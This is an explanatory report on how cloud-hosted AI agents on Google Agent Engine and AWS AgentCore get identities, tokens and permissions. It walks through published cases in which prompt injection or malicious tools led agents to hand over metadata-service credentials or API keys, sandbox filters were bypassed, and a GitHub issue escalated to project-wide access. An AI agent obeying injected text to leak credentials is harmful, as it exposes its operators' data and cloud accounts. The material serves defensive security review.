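# Credentials and Privileges in Cloud-Hosted AI Agent Platforms

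## How a hosted agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides the next step and calls other software to carry it out. An organisation can run an agent on its own machines or in a managed agent runtime, an environment that a cloud provider operates to run customers' agent code. Google sells one called Agent Engine as part of its Vertex AI machine-learning platform. In its 2026 documentation, Google calls the product Agent Runtime and places it in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime.

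An agent needs access to resources such as storage buckets, databases, or mailboxes to be of much use. The runtime therefore gives it an identity, which the cloud's other services use to determine what the agent may do. Anyone who gains control of the agent, or of code running beside it, can use the same permissions, so they also determine how much damage an attacker could do.

### One request from start to finish

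Suppose a company's finance team has deployed an invoice assistant on Agent Engine, and an employee asks which October invoices are still unpaid. The agent sends the model the question and a list of the agent's tools, which are ordinary functions that a developer wrote, each with a name and description for the model to read. The model returns the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a search of the invoice bucket for October. The agent's code then runs that function inside the runtime, and the function calls the storage service's API (programming interface).

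The storage service receives the function's request but not the conversation that led to it. The request carries an access token, a short-lived credential that lets its holder call an API as a given identity. The function obtained that token from the metadata service, which it reaches at a local address inside the machine. The storage service works out which identity the token represents, checks whether that identity may read the files, and returns either the files or an error. The model then uses the result to answer the employee.

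That check doesn't depend on the model's reasons for making a request. If a line of text in one of the invoices leads the model to ask for a different folder, the new request arrives with the same token and passes or fails on the same permissions. Those permissions belong to the identity under which the tool's code runs, not to the model. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, an agent that runs under a service account can reach every resource that the account can.

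### Principals, roles and permissions

Identity and access management (IAM) records which identities may do what to which cloud resources. In Google Cloud, a principal is the identity of a person or a system. A permission allows one operation, and its name usually gives the service, the resource and the verb. For example, storage.objects.get allows reading a stored object. A role is a collection of permissions. Administrators can grant only roles, not individual permissions, so a principal granted a role on a resource receives every permission in it, needed or not. Google maintains predefined roles for common tasks. Customers can create custom roles with exactly the permissions they want, but these take more upkeep. Google also offers a few "basic" roles that give broad access across services, but advises against using them in production.

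Where a role is granted matters as much as which role it is. Google arranges resources in a tree, with the organisation at the root, then folders, then projects, then the buckets and databases inside each project. A role granted at one level also applies to everything below it. Permission to read objects can be limited to a single bucket, but if it is granted on the project, it covers every bucket there, including any created later for an unrelated purpose. Finding out who can read a bucket therefore requires checking the policy on that bucket and the policies on everything above it.

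AWS uses the word "role" differently. An AWS role is itself an identity that a person or a piece of software can assume temporarily, and the role's policies list what it may do.

### Where the agent's identity comes from

A service account is an identity for software rather than a person. Customers create many of them for their own applications. Google creates and manages others, called service agents, which Google Cloud services use to act on a customer's resources. For example, Google Cloud's logging service needs a service agent to write logs into a customer's storage bucket.

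Google usually creates a service agent when the customer first uses the service in a project, and the customer makes no separate decision to create it. For many project-level service agents, another Google account that only manages service agents' roles then changes the project's policy to grant the new service agent the roles it needs. The audit log records this change. Service agents are easy to overlook because they are outside the customer's project and so do not appear in its list of service accounts. The console's IAM page also omits them until the viewer ticks a box to include role grants that Google provided.

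On Agent Engine, an agent runs as an account called the AI Platform Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the customer chooses something else. Google Cloud's *Service agents*, a reference list of all such accounts, shows that Google automatically grants this account a role of nearly the same name on the project, so its permissions apply throughout the project. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents share service accounts. If a team deploys ten agents with the default settings, all ten share one identity, and a role that an administrator adds for one agent is available to the other nine.

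Customers who want to grant the roles themselves can ask Google to create the service agents before they use the service. In that case, according to Google Cloud's *Create and grant roles to service agents*, Google grants no roles and the customer must grant them. The procedure exists mainly for teams that keep their IAM policies in configuration files. Tools such as Terraform revoke any role that the files do not mention, so applying the configuration can remove an automatic grant, and the service may stop working.

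The customer can also replace the default account. One option is to create a custom service account and grant it only the roles that the agent's code requires. The person who deploys the agent then needs a separate role that lets them use that account. The other option, which Google now recommends, is to give each agent its own identity.

The AWS equivalent is the execution role, whose permissions an agent or tool uses while it runs. The customer can write this role by hand. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains that if a developer configures an agent without naming a role, AWS's starter toolkit creates one. AWS now steers new projects to a newer command-line tool, the AgentCore CLI. The role's trust policy allows only the AgentCore service to assume it, and only on behalf of AgentCore resources in the customer's own account. Its permissions policy determines what the agent can do once the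 service has assumed the role.

The permissions policy that AWS publishes for this role covers what an agent needs to start and answer. It lets the agent download container images, which hold the agent's code, from any repository in the account and region. It also lets the agent write logs, traces and metrics, and invoke any foundation model on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. It doesn't let the agent read the customer's storage or databases; customers who want that must add the permission. For production, AWS advises restricting model access to named models and image downloads to the one repository that holds the agent's code.

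On either cloud, then, a developer can deploy an agent without reading its list of permissions. The way to fix overly broad permissions depends on the cloud. An AWS execution role sits in the customer's account, so the customer can edit its individual permissions. Google owns its default service agent and defines what that agent's role contains, so a customer who finds the role too broad is better off moving the AI agent to another identity.

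### Consumer, producer and tenant projects

Google's ownership of the default account raises the question of where the agent runs. Google divides its managed services among several projects, defined by who owns them. The customer owns the consumer project, where it has enabled the service, keeps its data, and controls the IAM policy. The producer project belongs to whoever publishes and maintains the service, which for Agent Engine is Google. The tenant project sits between the two. Google owns it and uses it to host the resources that serve a single customer, which keeps customers separate.

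The agent's code runs in the tenant project. *Double Agents*, a study of Agent Engine by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes that project as dedicated to one deployed instance. In Google's general definition, however, a tenant project is dedicated to one customer, so two agents of the same customer could share one.

The customer writes the agent's code, but the code runs in a project that Google owns and, by default, under an account that Google owns. That account, which Unit 42 calls a P4SA (for "per-project, per-product service agent"), holds a role in the customer's project. The customer can inspect and change what the account may do there, but Google grants any access the account has to Google's own projects, and the customer cannot control those grants.

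### Tokens and scopes

An API works only with tokens, not directly with accounts. Most of Google's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, regardless of how that person obtained them. Google issues them under OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application get limited access to an account without learning its password. An OAuth scope is a label on the token that sets this limit by restricting which APIs or kinds of data the token can be used for. For instance, a token with a read-only storage scope cannot be used to delete files.

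Access tokens expire soon, so an application that acts for a user over weeks or months also keeps a refresh token, which cannot call Google's APIs but can be used to obtain new access tokens. Someone who steals a refresh token also needs the application's client credentials to use it. The properties below come from Google Cloud's *Token types*.

| Credential | What it does | Lifetime | Can be revoked early? |
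|---|---|---|---|
| Service account access token | Calls APIs as the service account | One hour by default; up to 12 hours if the organisation's policy permits | No |
| User access token | Calls APIs on behalf of a user | One hour | Yes |
| Refresh token | Obtains new user access tokens | Until the user withdraws consent or another event revokes it; Google Cloud scopes bring it under a session limit | Yes |

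The "No" in the first row matters most for a hosted agent, because a defender who learns that somebody has copied the agent's service account token cannot revoke it. They can wait for the token to expire, or they can remove roles from the account, which also stops every other agent that shares it. Removing roles doesn't work instantly either, because IAM changes take some time to reach the access checks.

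When software assumes an AWS role, it receives temporary credentials consisting of an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token. These credentials carry no OAuth scopes. The closest equivalent is a session policy, which the software can supply when it assumes the role. A session policy can only narrow the permissions granted by the role's own policy.

### What a token can do in the end

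So far there are several separate limits on one request, and a reviewer needs to know how they combine. Effective access is what a token can do once all of them have applied:

*Effective access = (permissions that IAM allows ∩ the token's scopes ∩ any boundary policy) − explicit denials*

The sign ∩ stands for intersection, so an action is allowed only if it falls within every set. A boundary policy limits what other grants can allow but grants no permissions itself. Google's version, the principal access boundary, lists the resources that a principal is eligible to access. An explicit denial removes a permission no matter how many roles include it.

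An example that Google Cloud gives for virtual machines shows the rule at work, here with no boundary and no denial in place:

- The role allows: reading, creating and deleting objects in every bucket of the project.
- The token's scope allows: reading from storage.
- Effective access: reading objects in every bucket of the project.

If the scope instead covers all of Google Cloud but the role only permits reading, the token can still only read, because the role is now the narrower of the two. If a boundary policy leaves out this project, the token can't read anything in it. A deny policy on the project that lists the permission to read objects has the same effect. Google Cloud checks boundary, deny and allow policies together, and failing any one of these checks is enough for access to be refused. IAM also refuses access if it cannot evaluate a boundary policy that applies.

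Scopes are the weakest part of the formula. On a virtual machine, they are only the default that Google's command-line tool and client libraries use when requesting a token, and they do not apply to calls over gRPC, an alternative protocol for reaching the same services. For virtual machines, Google recommends setting the broad scope and restricting access through IAM roles.

AWS follows the same logic. Its *Policy evaluation logic* explains that a user can take only those actions allowed by all of the user's own permissions, any permissions boundary, and the policies that an organisation imposes on its member accounts. An explicit denial overrides any grant. However, AWS also lets a resource carry its own policy, and within one account a grant from either the user's or the resource's policy can be enough. A bucket's policy can therefore admit an execution role whose own policy never mentions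 the bucket. For some types of principal, AWS notes, such a grant takes effect even where a permissions boundary or session policy does not include the action. Boundaries on AWS are therefore slightly less strict than the general rule suggests, and checking only the execution role can underestimate what an agent can reach. An explicit denial is a safer way to block an action that must never happen.

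### Acting on its own authority or for a user

The invoice assistant could use its own identity or the employee's, and its effective access starts from that identity. According to Google Cloud's *Tokens overview*, the token for a program acting on its own behalf encodes only the program's identity. If the program acts for a user, the token also encodes the user's identity and an assurance that the program may act for that user.

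If the agent uses its own service account, the finance director and a summer intern can open the same files through it, because both their requests reach the storage service from the same account. Only the agent's code can give them different access. With delegated authority, the storage service applies the permissions of the user making the request, so the intern gets an error when requesting a file that only the director may open. The agent must first ask each user for consent, and it must then keep the users' tokens secure.

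A job that runs overnight with nobody present usually has to act under its own identity. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator*, the documentation for a tool that passes users' authority to agents, however, calls using the agent's own identity "problematic" for agents in Gemini Enterprise, because they work closely with a user and so act on that user's behalf. Google's newer per-agent identities, which Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced as generally available for Agent Engine, are meant to make an agent recognisable whether it acts as itself or for a user.

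An assistant that acts as itself can become what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to use its privileges for them. Suppose the invoice assistant's account can also read the bucket with the salary files, because somebody granted its role on the whole project. The intern has no access to that bucket, but asks the assistant for a salary, and the assistant fetches the file. Nobody has stolen a credential, and every access check has worked as designed, because the checks test only whether the assistant may read the file.

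The less privileged party can also be someone outside the company. A supplier with no account there may get the model to act on instructions written into an invoice. Delegated authority stops the intern, because the storage service would check the intern's own permissions. It does less against the supplier, because the assistant has the finance director's authority when the director opens the invoice. Narrow permissions help in both cases, which is the main reason to use them even where users' tokens are in place.

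Google Cloud acknowledges that a service agent's audit log may not show on whose behalf the agent acted. For some service agents, the log includes an additional field identifying the principal who started the job.

Cloud services can themselves be confused deputies, and the providers' standard defence is a policy condition on where a request originates. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation*, an article from a security company, describes a storage bucket that accepts log files from CloudTrail, AWS's service for recording account activity. Without such a condition in the bucket's policy, another customer's CloudTrail configuration could write to the bucket too. The trust policy for an AgentCore execution role contains two such conditions, one on the source account and one on the source resource. They prevent another AWS customer from getting AgentCore to assume the role, but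 they don't prevent a user or a document from leading the agent to misuse a role it has properly assumed.

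## How code inside the runtime obtains credentials

After AgentCore assumes an execution role, a metadata service delivers the role's credentials to the machine where the agent's code runs, so developers don't have to put keys in their code.

### From the role to the running code

AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS shuts down when the session ends. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, an article from a security company, describes how the credentials get there:

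1. The customer names an execution role when creating the agent or tool.
2. AgentCore assumes that role and receives temporary credentials for it.
3. AgentCore delivers the credentials to the microVM, where the metadata service offers them at a fixed local address.
4. When the agent's code needs an AWS service, for instance to read an invoice from storage, it fetches the credentials from that address and uses them to sign the request.

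Google Cloud works the same way. Its metadata server returns an access token for the service account attached to the machine, and Google's client libraries request one when the code hasn't supplied another credential. Google's bearer tokens and AWS's temporary credentials generally work from any other computer until they expire, but Google binds the tokens of some newer agent identities to one client.

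The metadata service requires no password, because the machine would then need a stored secret to get its first credential, which the service is meant to avoid. Instead, the service treats any program that can reach its local address as part of the workload. A request from the agent's own function looks the same as one from a library the function loaded or a script the model just wrote. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the microVM can get the role's credentials this way, whatever network mode the customer has chosen.

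The microVM separates one session from another. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, code inside it can't reach other customers' workloads. But the customer is responsible for what happens inside the microVM, including the safety of the agent's code and dependencies and its defences against hostile input.

### What a session token blocks

A fixed local address is an attractive target for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. For example, the invoice assistant might have a function that downloads a supplier's logo from a web address on the invoice. If the supplier puts the metadata service's address there, the function may fetch the role's credentials and return them in place of the image, even though the supplier has run no code on the machine.

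This attack works against the first version of AWS's metadata service, which answers the same plain request that a browser sends to open a page. In the second version, the caller must first send a different type of request to obtain a session token, then include that token in a header when requesting the credentials. The attack fails against this version because the logo function sends only plain requests and the supplier controls only the address. Code running on the machine can still complete both steps, just as the agent's own code does. Google's metadata server has a simpler check with a similar effect, refusing requests that lack a particular fixed header.

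In November 2025, Unit 42 reported to AWS that the metadata service in AgentCore's microVMs gave out role credentials without requiring a session token. The researchers had noticed this in Code Interpreter, an AgentCore tool that runs code for agents, but did not count it as a vulnerability there because anyone who can run code can also get a session token. AgentCore Runtime, however, hosts the agent's own logic and isn't meant to run a stranger's code, so an ordinary request-forgery flaw in an agent could have exposed its role credentials.

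According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, security researchers at Zenity Labs used a single prompt to make an agent send the forged request and give up its temporary credentials, which also gave access to other agents in the account. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon found criminals trying to reach cloud metadata services through request-forgery flaws in exposed AI applications in October and November 2026, though Amazon could not verify the outcome of every attempt.

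AWS changed the defaults on 14 February 2026. As Unit 42 describes the change, which version a microVM accepts depends on what the customer deployed and when:

| Resource | Account new to AgentCore's microVMs | Account that had already used them |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | Version 2 only | Version 2 only |
| Browser or Code Interpreter tool | Version 2 only | Both versions by default |
| Agent deployed before the change | Not applicable | Version 1 still works until the customer disables it |

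SC Media's report that AgentCore had moved "exclusively" to version 2 by February therefore omits some cases that a reviewer should check. For older agents, AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that makes a runtime accept only version 2 requests.

### Four ways in

Request forgery is only one way to reach the credentials. Whether a session token helps depends on how much the attacker controls.

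| Route | What the attacker controls | Does a session token stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request-forgery flaw | Usually just the address of a request | Usually |
| Malicious tool | Code in the agent's own process | No |
| Compromised dependency | Code that the agent's environment loads | No |
| Prompt injection | Text that influences which tools the model calls | Only if those tools can't run code or send the two-step request |

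A developer who installs a tool from an outside source is trusting its author with the agent's role. *Double Agents* shows what such an author could do. Unit 42's researchers deployed an agent on Agent Engine with a tool that requested the default service agent's token from the metadata service. They then used the token in the customer's project and in Google's own. The metadata service responded as Google designed it to, so the researchers did not need to exploit a flaw in it.

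A compromised dependency can also put an attacker's code inside the runtime, even when the developer chose nothing suspicious. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the hostile code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It collected secrets from environment variables, credential files and the environments of up to 300 other processes. The framework kept working normally, so developers had little reason to investigate. The package index quarantined both releases, but the attacker uploaded the second after the index had blocked the first.

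That malware also tried to request new identity tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from build systems. StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught it, said nobody had confirmed that any tokens were issued. Replacing every stored password would not revoke any tokens the cloud had already issued, and code that remained in the environment could request more. StepSecurity therefore advised affected teams to rebuild from a clean base and review the roles assigned to the machine's identity.

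Attackers can also use stolen credentials to compromise more packages. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* describes a series of attacks in March 2026 that began with a popular vulnerability scanner. The attackers reportedly used credentials from the build system of LiteLLM, a gateway that applications use to call many different models, to publish two LiteLLM releases containing the same credential stealer.

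In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions. What the attacker can make the agent do depends on its tools. If the agent can only search one invoice bucket, the text can't make it contact the metadata service. A tool that sends requests to any address can contact it, and one that runs shell commands can also get past the session-token requirement. The researchers in the Zenity case used the agent's web tool, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. AWS advises customers to check whether their agents' networking tools can reach services on the machine itself, and this check should also cover the metadata address.

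### Tools that are meant to run code

A code interpreter lets a model write and run a short program, perhaps to total a spreadsheet. An attacker who can submit code to the interpreter doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the interpreter is designed to run submitted code. The customer has to rely on limits on the interpreter's network access and its role's permissions.

AgentCore's Code Interpreter has a sandbox network mode, which AWS originally described as completely isolated from external networks. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, from the cloud security company Sonrai Security, tested whether this mode also protected the credentials of an interpreter's execution role. The test started with a user who could invoke a custom interpreter with such a role attached. The sandboxed code could still read from S3, Amazon's storage service, through its normal API, so the role's credentials had to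 be available inside the machine, and the metadata service supplied them. AgentCore rejected code that contained certain telltale text, but this filter was easy to get around.

The researcher then used the credentials outside the sandbox and successfully made a call that the sandbox's network had blocked. The network mode had restricted the code's connections but not the role's permissions. A user with few permissions could therefore gain all of the interpreter's permissions, as Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* had already found for interpreters with public network access. The theft is also hard to trace because CloudTrail does not log interpreter use by default, and it attributes later actions to the interpreter's role, where they can blend in with ordinary work.

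AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It also published guidance on AgentCore credentials, which recommends that a role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. This addresses Sonrai's case, because a user who already has all the role's permissions gains nothing by taking its credentials. It is less useful when the hostile code comes from someone other than those users.

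Unit 42 also found that sandboxed code could send data out through DNS lookups. AWS first responded by correcting its description of the mode. BeyondTrust (2026) reported in a 22 April update that AWS had since taken further steps and that this channel no longer worked.

An attacker may not even need permission to use the interpreter. On 28 September 2026, BeyondTrust described two flaws in a helper function that installs Python packages in it. The function, part of AgentCore's software development kit (SDK), built an installation command around each package name, and its checks let through some names that the system then ran partly as commands. Those commands could read the role's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* gives three conditions for the theft:

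- The attacker could influence the package name that the application passed to the helper.
- The application used a vulnerable version of the SDK.
- The customer had attached an execution role to a custom interpreter.

The first condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because the name could come from a user, a document the agent was processing, or the dependency file of an untrusted code repository.

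AWS needed two attempts to fix the problem. Its first bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), was published on 17 June and lists version 1.6.1 as the fix. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had reported the flaw, then found that the new check was still too permissive, and AWS published a second bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), on 23 July. Teams that upgraded only to version 1.6.1 are still exposed. Smith (2026) explains in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that version 1.18.1 makes the system read each name as plain text. AWS advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function.

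The microVM's isolation remained intact. The upgrade blocks this way of getting code into the interpreter, but code that gets in another way can still obtain the role's credentials. The surest remedy is to attach no role. According to BeyondTrust, Code Interpreter and Browser can run without a role, which leaves no credentials to steal, but agents on AgentCore Runtime must have one.

### From a public GitHub issue to a cloud project

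Agents also run in the automated systems that build and maintain software. Google used its open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort issues people filed in the agent's own GitHub repository. The repository is public, so an attacker could start an attack just by filing an issue.

*A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published by the AI security company Pillar Security on 18 August 2026, describes an attack in which instructions in the issue got the agent to run commands in the automated workflow, because a list meant to restrict its tools did not work properly. The attacker could use these commands to read an unencrypted cloud credential file on the machine and then authenticate as the workflow's service account. That account had permission to impersonate other service accounts, which gave the attacker Editor, one of Google's broad basic roles, on the whole project.

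Workload identity federation (the "WIF" in Pillar's title) lets software outside Google Cloud exchange proof of identity from its own platform for short-lived Google credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent key. But the attacker's commands ran inside the workflow that was allowed to obtain those credentials, so they had the same access as the workflow.

Google later clarified that the affected project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which limits what an attacker could have reached in this case. But the permission to impersonate other accounts came from the setup for Google's official GitHub Action for Gemini CLI, and Google directed users to a script that created it. Other teams that followed those instructions may have the same permission in projects that hold valuable data, and should check for it.

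Elad Meged of Novee Security found related weaknesses in the coding agents of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Google's software did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured. Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets, and Meged bypassed several successive fixes. Meged blames the software around the models more than the prompt injection, because one stage would approve a command that looked safe and another would publish the output by default.

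### Short-lived tokens and long-lived keys

Metadata services issue temporary credentials, so a thief has to get new ones when they expire. Many agents also hold an API key for an outside service such as a model provider, often in an environment variable or a file. Such a key typically works from any computer until someone revokes it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an account of losing a credential to an attacker (METR 2026). In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal AWS virtual machine, with a web dashboard that was meant to require a Google login. An AI had written much of the dashboard's code, and a fault in the code silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the system by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

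The attacker obtained an agent's API key by prompting the agent to reveal it, then used the key over three weeks to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to heavy usage and odd rate-limit errors from their own large evaluations. METR found no sign that the attacker had reached sensitive information. It has since added spending alerts where it can and now requires a security review before researchers put applications on the public internet.

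If the attacker had stolen a short-lived token, continued access would have depended on the machine, and shutting it down would have cut the attacker off soon afterwards. Because the attacker had copied an API key, METR had to revoke the key as well. A short-lived token would not have prevented the initial theft. It also would not have guaranteed a quick end to the misuse, because the attacker had installed a login key on the machine and could have returned for fresh tokens.

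Criminals now look for such keys systematically. Amazon reported that attackers' AI agents stole keys from exposed AI applications for about a month from 3 October 2026. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested each key and pooled the working ones to pay for the model requests used in further thefts. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on another attacker's server.

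Long-lived keys are probably common. Token Security, which sells identity security, found that 51% of the external actions it examined in agentic chatbots relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, said in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that a hard-coded key is still the fastest way to get a demonstration working, especially for business users who don't know OAuth. The US standards agency NIST recommends that agents instead use credentials issued on demand, for one intended recipient and only for as long as the task requires.

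## From an agent into customer and provider projects

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported that its researchers had taken the service agent token from their own test agent on Agent Engine. With that token, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, download private container images from Google's producer project, and open deployment files in the tenant project.

### The test

The researchers built the agent with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Any call to the agent triggered the tool that queried the metadata service. The tool returned the token, the name of the project hosting the agent, the identity the agent ran as, and the machine's OAuth scopes.

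The study measures what access an outsider would have after taking over an agent, but not how easily they could take over a well-built one, since the researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves.

Google has since changed the ADK's deployment process, and Unit 42 warns that its sample code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't say that the change affects which credentials an agent can obtain, so the change isn't evidence of a fix.

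### Every bucket in the consumer project

Unit 42 lists four storage permissions that the service agent held in the consumer project:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| storage.buckets.list | Listing the project's buckets |
| storage.buckets.get | Reading a bucket's settings, such as its location |
| storage.objects.list | Listing the files in a bucket |
| storage.objects.get | Reading a file |

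With all four permissions, an intruder who knows nothing about the project can list its buckets, list the files in each, and copy whatever looks useful. None of these permissions lets anyone create, change or delete a file, so Unit 42's heading for this part of its article, "From Agent to Storage Admin", overstates the result. Read access can still expose other systems, because buckets often hold database backups, exported logs and configuration files, and a password in one of them may work elsewhere.

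The service agent can access every bucket in the project because Google grants its role on the project. Suppose the invoice assistant's project also has a payroll bucket whose policy grants access only to the payroll team. A request for a payroll file with the service agent's token still succeeds, because the role on the project is enough.

The payroll team can't solve this by tightening the bucket's policy, because that policy can only add to the access the bucket inherits. Someone has to remove the role from the project, block the access with a deny or boundary policy, or move the payroll files to another project. Removing the role may break agents that still depend on it, so the company would first have to move them to another identity.

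One of the buckets may hold the agents' own code. Developers can deploy an agent to Google Cloud from source files, which requires no bucket, or from an object in a running program's memory, which Google's SDK packages and writes to a staging bucket. If that bucket is in the same project, the permissions that Unit 42 found let any agent on the default identity read other agents' packages, including any keys that developers left in the code.

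### Private images in the producer project

The researchers also tried the token on Google's own resources. The deployment logs had shown a private repository in Artifact Registry, Google's service for storing container images and other software packages. The token let the researchers download images from several private repositories. According to Unit 42, these images form the core of the software behind Agent Engine.

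To check whether the repositories were open to everyone, the researchers tried to access them with ordinary customer-controlled identities. Google refused, so the earlier access had come from the service agent's own permissions. Those permissions also let the researchers list the repositories' contents, including images they hadn't known about. Unit 42 calls this a misconfiguration because an attacker could use the list to map Google's internal software supply chain and look for outdated images.

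Unit 42 doesn't explain why a customer's service agent could read these images. The most likely reason is that Agent Engine uses the same account to fetch its base image when it deploys an agent, which would fit the log entries. If so, Google's setup work and the customer's code shared one identity, so the code received permissions that only the setup needed. Google could avoid this by using a separate identity for each.

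Downloading the images does little direct harm to customers, because the images contain Google's code and downloading them doesn't change what other customers run. Someone could still study the code and find a flaw to use against the service, though Unit 42 reports no such flaw.

### Deployment files in the tenant project

The researchers could also read storage buckets in the tenant project, where they found three files: an archive of instructions for building the agent's container, a list of the Python packages it needed, and the packaged agent. Unit 42 doesn't report reaching another customer's files.

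The build instructions contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets, including a restricted bucket. The researchers tried to open that bucket, but the service agent lacked permission, so they learned that it existed but nothing about its contents. The names alone give no access, but Unit 42 considers them sensitive because they could help an attacker choose the next target.

The agent was packaged in pickle, a Python format for saving objects to a file. Loading a pickle file can run code inside it, and Python's documentation warns against loading one from an untrusted source. If an attacker altered the agent's file, the runtime might run the attacker's code when it loaded the agent. The attacker could then regain access after the stolen token had expired.

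Unit 42 raises the possibility of code execution through the pickle file but did not test it, which it says was outside the scope of its investigation. The researchers only opened the file in a contained environment, where they found more of Google's proprietary source code. A real attack would also require permission to write to the bucket, and Unit 42 reports only reading from it.

Customers who deploy from memory also need to protect the package in their staging bucket, because someone who can write to that bucket might replace the package before deployment. Google Cloud's instructions tell the developer to ask for the Storage Admin role on the whole project, although the SDK only needs to write to the staging bucket. An administrator can grant the role on that bucket alone, which keeps the developer from changing files in the project's other buckets.

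### Google's response

Unit 42 shared its findings with Google, which revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and service agents. Google also advised customers to replace the default service agent with a custom service account ("bring your own service account").

Unit 42 also asked whether the service agent could change or override the base images that Google uses in production. If it could, someone with one customer's token might have been able to put hostile code into other customers' agents. Google said that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 reports this assurance but doesn't describe testing it.

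The revised documentation doesn't remove any permissions, but a custom service account lets the customer decide what the agent can read in the consumer project. It should also end the agent's access to Google's private images, since Google denied the researchers access to the repositories when they used a customer's service account. But this protects only customers who learn about the option and use it. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google narrowed the default role or stopped the service agent from reading the private images.

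### What the default role grants now

Google's documentation from mid-2026 still describes the same default identity and the same automatic grant on the project. Neither Google Cloud's setup instructions nor its list of service agents gives the permissions in the role, so a reader can't tell from them whether the four storage permissions remain. A customer can check by opening the role, roles/aiplatform.reasoningEngineServiceAgent, in the Google Cloud console and searching for the permissions by name. Google maintains the role and can change its permissions, so the result may become outdated.

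Customers should also check whether the service agent behind Agent Engine can read data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese version of a page about access to Vertex AI, warned in May 2025 that service agents' permissions may include read-only access to all the project's Cloud Storage resources and BigQuery data. Vertex AI has several service agents with different roles, so this doesn't establish that the one behind Agent Engine has BigQuery access.

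An administrator can also give the account further roles for one agent, and these remain after that agent is gone unless somebody removes them. A reviewer therefore has to list every role the account holds, including those the customer granted.

### Paths that customers create themselves

A company can limit what the default role can access by deploying its agents in a project that contains little else. But agents usually need data, so an administrator grants the agent's identity a role in a second project, and the identity can then access both projects.

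Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* describes how to give Vertex AI's service agents access to data in another project. The administrator copies the service agent's email address from its home project, switches to the project that holds the data, and adds the address there with the roles the agent needs. The same procedure works for a custom service account.

Google asks for such grants in several situations. The ones below come from that page, the setup instructions for Agent Engine, and Google Cloud's *Configure cross-project ADK agent access*, which explains how to connect an agent to Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product.

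| What the customer wants | Account that receives the role | Role in the other project |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI reads files from a bucket elsewhere | Vertex AI service agent | Storage Object Viewer |
| Vertex AI reads a BigQuery table elsewhere | Vertex AI service agent | BigQuery Data Viewer |
| Agent Engine loads a container image stored elsewhere | Vertex AI service agent | Artifact Registry Reader |
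| An agent runs under a service account from elsewhere | Vertex AI service agent | Service Account Token Creator |
| A Gemini Enterprise app uses an agent hosted elsewhere | Gemini Enterprise service agent | Discovery Engine Service Agent |

By default, agents run as the Reasoning Engine service agent, which is a different account from the Vertex AI service agent in the table, so a reviewer has to check both.

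#### One path across three projects

Suppose the invoice assistant runs in a project called finance-agents. Employees use it through a Gemini Enterprise app in a project called staff-apps, and the company keeps its older invoices in finance-archive. Two administrators connect these projects:

1. One gives the Gemini Enterprise service agent from staff-apps the Discovery Engine Service Agent role in finance-agents, so that the app can use the assistant.
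2. The other gives the assistant's identity, the default service agent of finance-agents, the Storage Object Viewer role in finance-archive, so that it can read the older invoices.

An employee now sends a question through staff-apps, which starts the assistant in finance-agents. The assistant then fetches a file from finance-archive. The employee needs no role in finance-archive because the storage service checks only the assistant's identity.

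The company wanted this path, but both grants are wider than the task requires. Under Google's instructions, the Gemini Enterprise role applies to all of finance-agents, although the app needs only one agent there. The Storage Object Viewer role on finance-archive covers every bucket in that project, and any other agent that runs as the default service agent can use it too. An attacker who stole the assistant's token could request files from finance-archive directly, without going through the app.

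Storage Object Viewer doesn't include permission to list a project's buckets, so an attacker would have to learn the buckets' names some other way. The assistant's code or configuration probably contains at least one of them.

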